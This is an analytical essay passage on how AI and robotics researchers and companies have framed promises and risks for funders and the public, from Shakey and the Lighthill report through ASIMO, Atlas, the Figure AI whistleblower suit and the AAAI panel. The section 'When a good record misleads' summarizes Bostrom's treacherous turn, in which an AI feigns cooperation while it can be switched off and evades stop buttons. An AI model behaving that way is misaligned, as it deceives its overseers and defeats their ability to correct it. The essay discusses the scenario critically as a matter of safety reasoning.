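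The general presumably had a weapon in mind, though his words could also describe a small bulldozer. Hart does not record what anyone replied. He told the story more than forty years later, at a celebration, so he may have embellished it. Still, it illustrates a problem with promising military usefulness. SRI had offered a machine that would look at things and report back. A funder who accepts that offer may have further uses in mind, and the researchers cannot limit them by describing only the one they prefer.

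Shakey's computer was one of the first on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which sent data in small units called packets. A government auditor asked Hart whether he had received some eight billion packets, whether he had inspected them and whether he had found any tarnish or corrosion. Hart assured him that there was no corrosion. The auditor could count deliveries, but he could not tell whether SRI was any closer to building a reconnaissance machine.

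### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded by the Department of Defense to have a direct relation to a military function. Officials had previously been able to support a laboratory because its science looked promising and might prove useful some day, but the amendment meant they had to be able to name the use. Nilsson, in a later history of AI that Muehlhauser quotes, describes the effect on DARPA as a shift from basic research to research tied to a mission.

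SRI's funders renewed Shakey's contract through 1971. Nilsson recalled that DARPA then said "no more robots," a decision Hart blamed on the amendment. The project ended in 1972, and Shakey's last public demonstration was in the summer of 1973.

The amendment cannot be the whole explanation, because Shakey had a military purpose on paper from the start and a law that favoured military purposes should have helped it. Perhaps officials no longer believed in the automaton that would count tanks, or thought it too far off to qualify as a mission. Feigenbaum gives a simpler reason: DARPA had become less interested in robotics and more interested in speech understanding and programs that drew on stored expert knowledge. SRI went on to work in both areas. Neither was obviously more military than a reconnaissance robot, so a change in what officials thought would work probably mattered at least as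 much as the law.

The team wanted to keep developing the software anyway. Nilsson said they replaced the robot in their plans with a person who would follow the program's instructions. "That kept us going for a couple of years, then DARPA saw through that." He told this as a joke, and without the documents nobody can say exactly what SRI wrote to the agency. The arrangement can be defended, because a program that can direct a person through a task is useful in itself. But "saw through" implies that the new description hid how much of the old project had survived. If so, the description was selective at best, and it was misleading if it led officials to believe they were paying for something new.

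Shakey never did the scouting that SRI had offered, but the project produced methods that are still in use. Most route-finding programs in digital maps use some variant of A*, the Mars rover Curiosity plans its path with a descendant of it, and most modern planning programs use rules in the style of STRIPS. Hart says that nobody could have recognized or anticipated these effects in 1972. A completely accurate proposal in 1965 would therefore have said that the work was likely to produce something valuable and that nobody knew what. The Mansfield Amendment made proposals like that harder to fund.

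### The Lighthill report

British researchers depended on the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science. The council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he accepted the value of automating particular industrial and scientific tasks, and of using computers to study the brain. He thought engineers could judge the first kind of work by their own standards, and biologists the second. He mainly criticized the research that was supposed to link the two, especially the building of general-purpose robots. He argued that its results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised.

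His main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a robot has ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, but 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. A program that works well in a few rooms of painted blocks may therefore be useless in a real building, and a faster computer gives only limited help. Researchers could reply that they were already working on this problem. Methods such as A* are designed to avoid examining every possibility, and researchers could find out how well they work on harder problems by trying them. But researchers who gave this reply would be asking funders for more patience, which is hard to get after a promise has failed.

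According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report formed the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Lighthill complained that the machines could do too little. Neither he nor the officials who gave up on Shakey warned that the machines were dangerous. British researchers could not have protected themselves by playing down the risks, because they were being judged against their own predictions of success.

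Nilsson regards the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times for AI. In his view, the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment made life difficult for basic research, but the promise of important applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, found it in a state of "explosive growth".

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Muehlhauser concludes that by then most researchers had learned to guard against overoptimistic predictions, and that few experts still discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect.

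### Five years or ten

Researchers who named a use for their work usually named a date as well. In his 1983 draft, Samuel complained of short deadlines, including a five-year schedule that ARPA had set for research on speech recognition. He had objected that the work certainly called for ten years. This was probably the same national speech project to which, in Feigenbaum's account, ARPA had shifted its money from robotics. Samuel also objected that the researchers had plainly chosen goals that would let them show positive results in the time allowed, though he did not criticize the quality of their work.

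A deadline of this kind can distort research without anyone saying anything untrue. Suppose a laboratory must demonstrate a speech recognizer within five years. It can restrict the vocabulary and the subject until the program works, and then report accurately that the program has met its target. But the funder may not learn whether the method would ever work on ordinary conversation. Samuel thought that ordinary conversation depended on learning, because nobody teaches children to talk by giving them a list of rules. He also thought research that avoided the problem of learning would eventually stall.

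Samuel gave a worse example from an earlier period, a crash programme in machine translation that "got exactly nowhere because of time constraints". In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Samuel blamed the schedule, but the problem may instead have been too hard for the methods of the day, in which case a longer schedule would only have delayed the failure.

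His estimate of ten years for speech also deserves some caution. One of his failed predictions from the 1960s was that people would converse freely with computers by 1984. If an experienced researcher could misjudge a date so badly, officials had some reason to insist on early results. But they could have got those results without pretending that the whole problem would take five years, for instance by funding ten years of work and reviewing it at intervals.

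By the early 1980s researchers had a more dependable product to sell, the *expert system*, which is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to one narrow task. They could now promise financial benefits that companies could check. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

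Governments soon made larger promises. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. In Muehlhauser's reading, the commercial excitement of these years was mostly about narrow programs that would save money, and hardly at all about machines as intelligent as people.

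Samuel did not object to expert systems, but he regretted how demand for them was affecting research. Companies preferred building them to supporting basic research, and "the lure of big money" drew away the people best able to do that research. University researchers often started on a fundamental question and then became absorbed in its applications. Some older researchers, who remembered the forecasts of the 1960s, cautioned younger colleagues against claiming too much.

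## Robots shown as toys and household helpers, 1999 to 2026

From the late 1990s, companies that hoped to put robots in homes and public places had to persuade the public, and sometimes investors, that people would be safe around the robots. They also had to worry about how their products looked, as companies selling expert systems had not, because people judge a robot by its body and by what they see it do.

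A robot's form can reassure people whatever software it runs. Being small and light makes a robot safer because it does less damage if it falls on someone, but a shape like a pet's or a child's only suggests that it will behave like one. Staging can add to the reassurance, since makers who script a task choose the objects, the floor and the order of events, and can leave out hazards such as a toddler running into the room. If a hidden person controls the robot remotely, viewers may credit the robot with that person's judgement. A demonstration can mislead in these ways without any false statement, and whether it does depends mostly on who or what the audience believes is in control.

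### Honda and the Vatican

Honda worried about its robot's public image before the public had seen it. The project began in 1981, when Hiroyuki Yoshino, later the company's president, gathered half a dozen engineers to think of something useful to build. According to Deseret News, Honda had just won an exhausting fight with Yamaha for the motorcycle market, and its leaders wanted a nobler goal to restore the engineers' morale. They considered bioengineering before settling on robots, perhaps for nursing or housekeeping. By 1996 they had P-2, a humanoid robot that could climb stairs and turn on a light switch.

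As Honda prepared to unveil P-2, Yoshino and the engineer Katsuyoshi Tagami saw a CNN report about a violent demonstration by American fundamentalists with uniforms and rifles. They began to fear that religious groups would object to a machine in human form. They had also gathered from Hollywood films that Americans were paranoid about robots. Tagami explained that people in the West think of robots as labourers who take jobs from humans, and that "soon they are ruling humans."

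In December 1996 Yoshino sent Tagami to Rome to consult Joseph Pittau, a priest who headed the Pontifical Gregorian University and knew Honda's founder. Tagami told him the company thought Catholics might object to a robot, since their church opposed human cloning. Tagami recalled that Pittau walked him to the Sistine Chapel, showed him Michelangelo's painting of God creating man, and said that building a robot meant using one's imagination to make something useful, not playing God.

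Pittau, by then an archbishop, confirmed the meeting and said he had told Tagami that any robot that helped people, especially the sick or handicapped, "would be welcome". But he did not remember hearing or speaking of "humanoid" robots, although the human shape was what had worried Honda. He may have forgotten, or Tagami may not have made the point clearly. Pittau had given only his own opinion, in a private conversation several years before ASIMO, the robot that followed P-2, existed. Yet the Kurzweil Library's *Why Did Honda Build a Humanoid Robot* (2001), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, states that the Vatican had assured Honda the Church would not complain about ASIMO.

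Honda unveiled ASIMO in 2000. The robot was four feet tall, and Deseret News called it "tubby-looking". It could dance, shake hands and answer simple questions. On New Year's Eve it walked onstage during a live television show that about half of Japan's households were watching. Honda planned to rent it out as a museum guide or wedding performer, and the company's top robot engineer hoped it would one day fetch a can of beer from the refrigerator.

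Yoshino ruled out military use. Shortly after the unveiling, he said, a senior Chinese officer asked for a demonstration, and Honda politely declined. Shakey's builders would have found it harder to turn away a general, because the military was paying for their robot. Honda was spending its own money on ASIMO, reportedly tens of millions of dollars, so it could choose its audience and had no outside funder to reassure. It feared a public-relations disaster that would hurt the company, whose main business was cars and motorcycles.

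ASIMO's planned jobs looked harmless partly because they required so little of it. According to the Kurzweil Library's summary, the robot "has no brain", meaning no AI functions. That is unfair, since ASIMO could keep its balance and answer questions, but a robot that shakes hands at a wedding has few decisions to make. Its polite behavior showed Honda's skill with legs and motors and was hardly evidence about AI.

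The engineers did not rely on ASIMO's cheerful shape to make it safe. In its own account of the project, Honda says the research included how to protect people when the robot fell over. Honda also treats a fully autonomous two-legged robot that could share a living space with people as something still to be created. Yoshino had expected to sell ASIMO to consumers for about the price of a car, but Honda stopped developing it in 2018 to concentrate on more practical uses of the technology. ASIMO made its last active appearance in 2022.

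### Google and the Atlas video

Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, had a more military background. In 2005 it created BigDog, a four-legged robot, with help from a military grant. Google bought the company in 2013. Fortune (2017) reports that the BigDog project ended in late 2015 because the robot was too loud for foot soldiers who needed to stay hidden.

On 23 February 2016, Boston Dynamics published a video of the latest version of its humanoid robot, Atlas. Meyer (2016) noted that Atlas now carried its own power supply instead of trailing a cable, and could open doors and stack shelves. The Bloomberg report excerpted by Keay (2016), in *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up for Sale in Robotics Retreat*, describes one robot trudging through snow, another staying upright while a man pushes it with a hockey stick, and a third getting up after a fall. The report called the video "awe-inspiring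 and scary".

In the video, Atlas walked, did chores and recovered from being pushed. Only the man with the hockey stick acted aggressively. But Atlas looked and moved like a person, and it did work that people are paid to do. Its competence may have unsettled viewers more than anything else.

Courtney Hohne, a director of communications at Google and spokeswoman for its experimental laboratory, X, wrote in emails on an internal forum that the technology press was excited but that some people were calling the robot "terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". Discover's *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem* quotes her suggestion that colleagues "distance X from this video". She said Google would not comment, because it had little to add and "we don't want to answer most of the Qs it triggers". According to The Drive's *Google Is Scared of Boston Dynamics’ Terrifying Robots, Too*,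 she also wanted to avoid setting off "a whole separate media cycle". Splinter's *Google bidding farewell to company that makes 'terrifying' robot videos* explains that the public learned of this only because somebody accidentally shared the emails, along with a meeting memo, with many Google employees.

Hohne was recommending silence rather than benign framing, since she did not ask anyone to call Atlas harmless. The quoted passages also don't suggest that she thought it was dangerous or that Google was hiding a known hazard. But some of the questions she preferred not to answer were probably good ones. A robot that lifts boxes onto shelves could clearly affect the jobs of people who do that work, and twenty years earlier Tagami had expected Western audiences to worry about robots' effect on jobs.

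In March 2016 Bloomberg reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had put Boston Dynamics up for sale. As with IBM's game programs, there is better evidence for a commercial explanation than for the more memorable one, that the frightening video led to the sale. The Robot Report, a trade publication, suggested that fears of "killer robots" and lost jobs might have hurt the partnership. But in the leaked material, an adviser to Alphabet's chief executive worried that Boston Dynamics would need a decade to generate significant revenue, and Discover judged that the lack of a product in the next few years mattered more than the publicity. Fortune (2016) adds that Google's robotics division had reportedly suffered a major blow in 2014, when its leader, Andy Rubin, left. Keay, who runs an industry group for robotics companies, was not surprised by the sale, because Boston Dynamics had never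 really become part of Google.

A week after the Atlas video appeared, *Video Shows Google's Robotic Dog Playing With a Real Dog* (Eadicicco, 2016) described Spot, a four-legged robot from the same company, playing with a pet. The timing may be a coincidence, but comparing Spot with BigDog shows how much people's impression of a robot depends on staging. BigDog also had four legs and came from the same company, but people had seen it presented as equipment for soldiers, while this video showed Spot as a playmate. A viewer who knew only Spot would have had little reason to think about BigDog.

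### Chores by remote control

By 2025 several companies were promising humanoids for the home. That October, the robotics firm 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout from another room. 1X said openly that its operators would also guide customers' robots through chores the software could not yet manage. Tesla had shown its Optimus humanoids serving drinks and chatting with guests at an event in October 2024, partly under remote human control.

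Operating a robot remotely is a legitimate way to collect training data. The software can learn from the operator's movements, and a company may need thousands of examples of a task such as loading a dishwasher. A remotely controlled demonstration also shows what the hardware can do. If a person can pick up a wine glass using the robot's hands, the hands are delicate enough for the task. But the person decides where to reach, how hard to grip and when to stop, so the demonstration shows that the robot is safe with a careful operator, not that it is safe when its software is in control.

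The operator introduces a different risk, because someone outside the household has to see into the home to guide the robot. A firm that describes the robot as a helper without mentioning the person watching through it therefore leaves out a risk, even if the robot does every chore well.

Some experts doubt that such robots will become skilful enough for the home. In September 2025 Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in an essay that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous, however much money venture capitalists and technology companies spend on training them. If he is right, investors have been misled more about the robots' usefulness than about their danger, though a clumsy robot can still be strong enough to hurt someone.

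### The safety plan at Figure

Figure AI, a Californian company founded in 2022, released a demonstration in 2024 in which its Figure 01 robot gently handed an apple to someone who had asked for something to eat. The robot appeared to choose its own actions in response to ordinary speech. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and a firm owned by Jeff Bezos put $675 million into Figure in February 2024, and that the company forecast more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, bringing in $9 billion in revenue.

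Robert Gruendel, a robotics safety engineer, joined Figure after the demonstration and became its head of product safety. In a lawsuit, he alleges that he found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes what he says happened next. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, at first approved his safety plan, though they told him they disliked written product requirements. Early in 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a second plan and called a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer.

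His most important allegation about relations between researchers and funders concerns a safety plan he prepared for a presentation to two prospective investors. He says that the investors liked the plan and that he warned executives not to "downgrade" it, but that the executives then "gutted" it the same month Figure closed a large investment round. He told the executives that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

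Other allegations concern the robot itself. In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard Figure 02, the successor to Figure 01, could hit. He says that it moved at "super-human speed" and generated twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot also allegedly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. Gruendel wanted an emergency stop button to protect the staff, and says that the company started work on one but more or less abandoned it. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds the allegation that someone removed a safety feature to improve the robot's appearance, without the safety staff's approval.

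Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction". Two weeks later, Figure (2025) announced more than $1 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*. In October it presented its next model, Figure 03, as a robot for household chores. Gruendel filed his complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods" that it would "thoroughly discredit in court". In the weeks after the filing, no court had tested either side's version.

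Gruendel says that the day after the impact test, an executive told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". That is hard to reconcile with poor performance, though his standing could have fallen between July and September. The raise is also slight evidence against the idea that Figure was determined to punish him for finding dangers, but someone may have approved it before the test.

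A verdict might not settle whether anyone misled investors. Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination under California laws that protect employees who raise concerns about safety or working conditions. Under one of these laws, courts presume retaliation when an employee is dismissed within 90 days of a complaint, and the employer must then rebut the presumption. A jury could therefore find that Figure fired him for complaining without deciding the question about investors. It could also find that he performed poorly without deciding whether the robot can fracture a skull.

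The lawsuit may never establish the facts needed to tell whether the investors were misled. A company may change a safety plan for good reasons, such as a test showing that one of the measures does not work. If the executives meant to follow the plan when they presented it, their statement was true at the time. It became misleading if they cut the plan before the investors had committed their money, without telling them. If they never intended to carry out the plan, the statement was false from the start. These differences matter legally as well as morally, because even a private company may not deceive its investors.

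Gruendel says the investors were pleased to see a detailed plan for dealing with the robot's dangers. Figure allegedly took credit for the plan and then did not keep it. The investors' reaction suggests that a company seeking money does not always gain by keeping quiet about risk. In a safety plan, a company acknowledges that its product could hurt someone but also presents itself as competent to prevent it. Both matter to an investor who expects to sell robots to families.

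### What a gentle robot is evidence of

The apple demonstration and the impact test involved different models, but the results would be compatible even if they came from the same one. A robot that passes someone an apple gently can still have motors strong enough to kill. Figure could reasonably argue that the force in an impact test has little to do with normal use, as long as its software limits the robot's speed around people. But nobody can assume that the software works during a malfunction, which is when the robot allegedly punched the refrigerator.

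Statisticians can estimate roughly how much evidence successful trials provide about a robot's reliability. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, then with 95% confidence its true rate of failure is below about 3/*n*. A robot that completes 300 chores in a row without hurting anyone could therefore still have a failure rate close to 1%. At that rate, a household robot that did 20 chores a day would fail dangerously about once every five days. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 chores without a dangerous failure. Even at one in 100,000, the 200,000 robots that Figure has forecast would have a total of 40 dangerous failures a day if each did 20 chores a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, and carefully staged trials do not.

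A demonstration therefore gives some evidence about the robot on the stage, but much less about AI in general. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that future, more capable AI systems will be seriously dangerous, then watches a household robot behave harmlessly all afternoon. How far should that reduce her estimate?

The answer depends on how much more likely the harmless afternoon would be if AI were going to turn out safe. Even in a world where advanced AI later becomes dangerous, today's household robots would nearly always behave well, because they are too limited to do much else. Say that the probability of a harmless afternoon is 0.99 if danger lies ahead and 0.995 if it does not. These figures are invented, but they express the idea that present behaviour hardly distinguishes the two cases. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,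 then gives

*P*(danger | harmless afternoon) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.995) ≈ 0.0995.

Her estimate falls from 10% to about 9.95%. She has learned something, but too little to affect any decision she might make.

If an operator was controlling the robot, even this small change disappears and the estimate stays at 10%, because the operator is equally likely to be polite whether or not advanced AI will be dangerous. The same is true if the robot was following a fixed script, since it would behave the same way in either case.

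Seeing the robot misbehave would change her estimate more than seeing it behave well. On the same figures, misbehaviour is twice as likely if danger lies ahead (a probability of 0.01) as it is if not (0.005), so seeing it would raise her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 18%. This is one reason to publish failures as well as successes. A company that films 50 attempts and releases only the best one leaves out the most informative evidence.

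A hundred harmless afternoons with a robot are unlikely to be independent pieces of evidence. If the danger would come only from abilities that the robot doesn't have, the hundredth afternoon repeats what the first one showed. If each afternoon did provide independent evidence of the same strength, the hundred together would meaningfully reduce the estimate, to about 6%.

A test would be more useful if a dangerous system would probably fail it. If a system that was going to be dangerous had only a 50% chance of passing, and a safe one had a 99.5% chance, a single pass would reduce the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 5%. Having a robot hand over an apple is not a test of this kind, and such tests are hard to design for systems that nobody has built yet.

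The same reasoning applies to alarming demonstrations. In one video, Atlas kept its balance when a man pushed it with a hockey stick. Engineers would want even a perfectly obedient robot to do that, so it was not evidence that robots will turn on people. The video did give viewers reason to think that machines were getting better at physical work, and so more reason to worry about jobs than about killer robots.

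### When a good record misleads

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, described how a long record of safe operation could mislead people. Such a record seems better evidence than a demonstration because nobody stages it. Bostrom imagines AI gradually taking over more work in cars, factories, homes and armies. There are accidents at first, such as a driverless truck crashing or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators find that the systems made errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter ones. These have fewer accidents, and people naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer.

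Developers then build a system that is far more capable than any before it, and it behaves well when they test it in a confined environment. They trust it because earlier systems had behaved badly for lack of intelligence and improved as they gained more. By now, companies and careers also depend on continuing. But the system has goals that conflict with the developers', and its good behaviour can't be trusted because it is intelligent enough to understand that it must cooperate while people can still switch it off. It waits until they no longer can, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

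This scenario shows only that disaster could follow a good record, not that it will. It depends on the final system having unintended goals and being able to hide them. Someone who doubts either assumption can accept the logic and still think the outcome unlikely. But the scenario shows a weakness in the argument from experience, because the good behavior of weak systems supports trust in a strong one only if both behave well for the same reasons.

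An engineer could reply that Bostrom leaves out what people learn from years of working with weaker systems. Besides building up a record, engineers learn how machines fail, how to limit the damage and which warnings to take seriously. Honda's engineers could learn how to protect people from a falling humanoid only by working with one that fell. Aviation became much safer this way, as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers and airlines changed their designs and procedures. On this view, society would already have tested safety practices when a very capable AI arrived, and would be better prepared than if it had never built household robots.

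The reply is strong where new failures resemble old ones. For example, an emergency stop that works on a clumsy robot will probably work on a more graceful one. The reply is weaker against the failure Bostrom describes, because a stop button designed for a malfunctioning machine may not stop one that anticipates its use. Some existing safety practices would still carry over, such as letting outsiders inspect a system and not treating its good behaviour in a test as proof that it is safe.

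But people learn from practice only if they record what goes wrong. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses, and that he began to worry that nobody was counting them. If so, the company could have gone years without a serious injury and learned very little from that time. Its safety record would have looked the same to an investor as that of a company that had investigated every minor accident.

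## Warnings and the fear of losing funding, 2000 to 2019

After 2000, some scientists worried about how people would react to colleagues who had begun to warn the public about machines that nobody had yet built. Honda and Google worried about how people would react to a robot, but a company can decline to comment on its own video, while a research field cannot stop a member from writing for a magazine.

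In April 2000, Wired magazine published the best known of these warnings, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The article argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could threaten human survival. Joy was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted in a reply that Joy had also co-chaired a committee advising the US president on information technology.

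Joy thought that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, unlike bombs, could copy themselves, so the damage from one accident or one malicious person might keep growing. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought people could build these technologies with knowledge alone, without a large factory. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough for the intelligent robots that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted. But faster computers do not guarantee intelligent robots, and the argument also assumes that somebody can build a machine that copies itself. Later in the essay, Joy proposed that scientists give up some lines of research, which threatened their funding more directly than a warning would.

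### The quarrel over molecular machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined *molecular assemblers*, devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by positioning molecules precisely. He expected enormous benefits but wrote that the machines also threatened life on Earth. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later won a Nobel Prize, read the book in 1991 and credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology. He became a leading campaigner for a national research programme in the field. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Rudy Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. He explained that Smalley considered assemblers impossible and thought speculation about their dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

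A great deal of money was at stake. US federal agencies gave out almost $1 billion for nanotechnology research in 2004, according to the historian Patrick McCray.

In his opening letter, Drexler accused Smalley of fearing that warnings would hinder funding. He quoted Smalley's remark that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the federal programme should go ahead. Drexler replied that he had always treated the danger as a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. If the Life interview is genuine, Minsky had given the Pentagon a similar reason to pay for AI in his remark about the Russians. Drexler and Smalley both wanted governments to fund nanotechnology but disagreed about whether frightening people would help.

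Smalley also argued on technical grounds that a machine controlling every atom in a chemical reaction would need more tiny fingers than could fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as conveyors bring parts together in a factory, and the atoms would then rearrange themselves as they do in any reaction. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Getting the right one, he said, requires something like an enzyme, but known enzymes need water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler believed that precise positioning could largely replace both the enzyme and the water. He cited calculations, but neither man could point to a working assembler or a proof that one was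 impossible.

Smalley ended his letter by describing a talk he had given to some 700 schoolchildren near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays beforehand, and nearly half assumed self-replicating robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. In 2004 The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, described this as an emotional appeal by a man who had stopped trying to win by scientific reasoning. This description is a little unfair, because most of the letter is about chemistry.

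Drexler (2004) soon made a broader accusation in *Nanotechnology*, claiming that a coalition of researchers and officials had used the excitement about molecular machines to win money for unrelated work. He said the coalition's leaders had then tried to define nanotechnology so as to exclude these machines, partly because they feared that public concern about their dangers would interfere with funding. The New Atlantis later reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006.

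Drexler's account would predict this, but officials who simply agreed with Smalley about the chemistry would also have refused the money. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, called the story of a hijacked programme misleading "at almost every point". He argued that Drexler had originally drawn the wrong lessons from biological machines, which work on different principles from gears and cogs because physics in water at the nanoscale is so unlike everyday physics. He also estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and said that the quarrel did not matter elsewhere. If fear for an American budget had been the main obstacle to building assemblers, scientists in Japan, Korea or China could have built them.

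Smalley's words show that he wanted to protect the funding, but not that he invented his chemical objections for that purpose. A chemist with no programme to protect could have raised the same objections.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel on AI's long-term effects. The panel's task included responding to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. AAAI lists 25 members, who discussed the subject for several months. Many of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

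Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. That research was under a moratorium at the time. But in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

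The panel was sceptical about an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of computers designs a more intelligent one. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Its members still wanted more research on checking how complex systems would behave. They discussed criminals who might use AI to study their victims, legal liability for a machine's decisions, and machines that appear to care about people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is plainly too harsh in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where he gives the panel as an example just after defining a group of "deniers" who reject any concern about AI.

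His criticism of the panel's advice on public communication is stronger. Horvitz and Selman reported a suggestion that researchers tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists were comfortable. Yet some panellists said the field needed a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely one was. A researcher can reasonably think something improbable before studying it closely, but if she tells the public only that experts are comfortable, and not that they have yet to do much of the relevant work, her statement is selective in the sense used for the invented robot.

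The experts were not unanimous. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace and control of AI. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, he said that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. The panel had wanted to calm people, but the post describes a front-page New York Times article about it headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

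The interim report does not mention funding, so it is not evidence that the panellists were protecting theirs. Horvitz came closer to discussing funding five years later, when he founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University programme that would publish a report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) asked how anxiety about losing control of AI, which some considered premature or mistaken, might slow or stop research that could help humanity. He thought delays in bringing AI into hospitals were already causing deaths, so in his view public fear could do harm as well as cost researchers money.

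He also asked whether a disaster was possible and what could prevent it. But he expected studies of these questions to reduce anxiety, by showing either that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to make them less likely. He did not mention that a study might find people were not anxious enough.

### The dispute over *Superintelligence*

Opinion among researchers began to shift at about this time. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had thought warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Many researchers had not predicted that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, would improve so much with more data and computing power. The shift suggests that at least some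 of the earlier scepticism was sincere, since it weakened when the evidence changed.

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates soon expressed concern about AI in public. Several prominent researchers thought this alarm was foolish. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now led research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison allows that the problem could arise but implies that nobody needs to work on it now. Whether anybody does depends on how long a solution would take as well as how far away the problem is. If safety took 40 years to work out and superintelligence took 30, researchers who started now would finish ten years too late.

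In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, gave its annual "Luddite Award", named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, to "alarmists" about AI. It singled out Musk and Hawking, although Musk had helped to found an AI laboratory, OpenAI, the month before. ITIF's president argued that talk of doomsday would frighten policymakers and the public and erode support for research.

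The first AI100 report, written by a panel of researchers and published in September 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, though few of the people who were worried claimed that a catastrophe was close. The report also warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, and so hinder work on making it safe.

That same month Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and had also been on the AAAI panel, published a survey of AAAI's fellows. He approached 193 fellows, and 80 answered. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that experts did not regard it as a threat. But he had asked only when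 superintelligence would arrive, so the 92.5% would have included anyone who expected it in 30 years and feared it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made much the same objection in a published reply.

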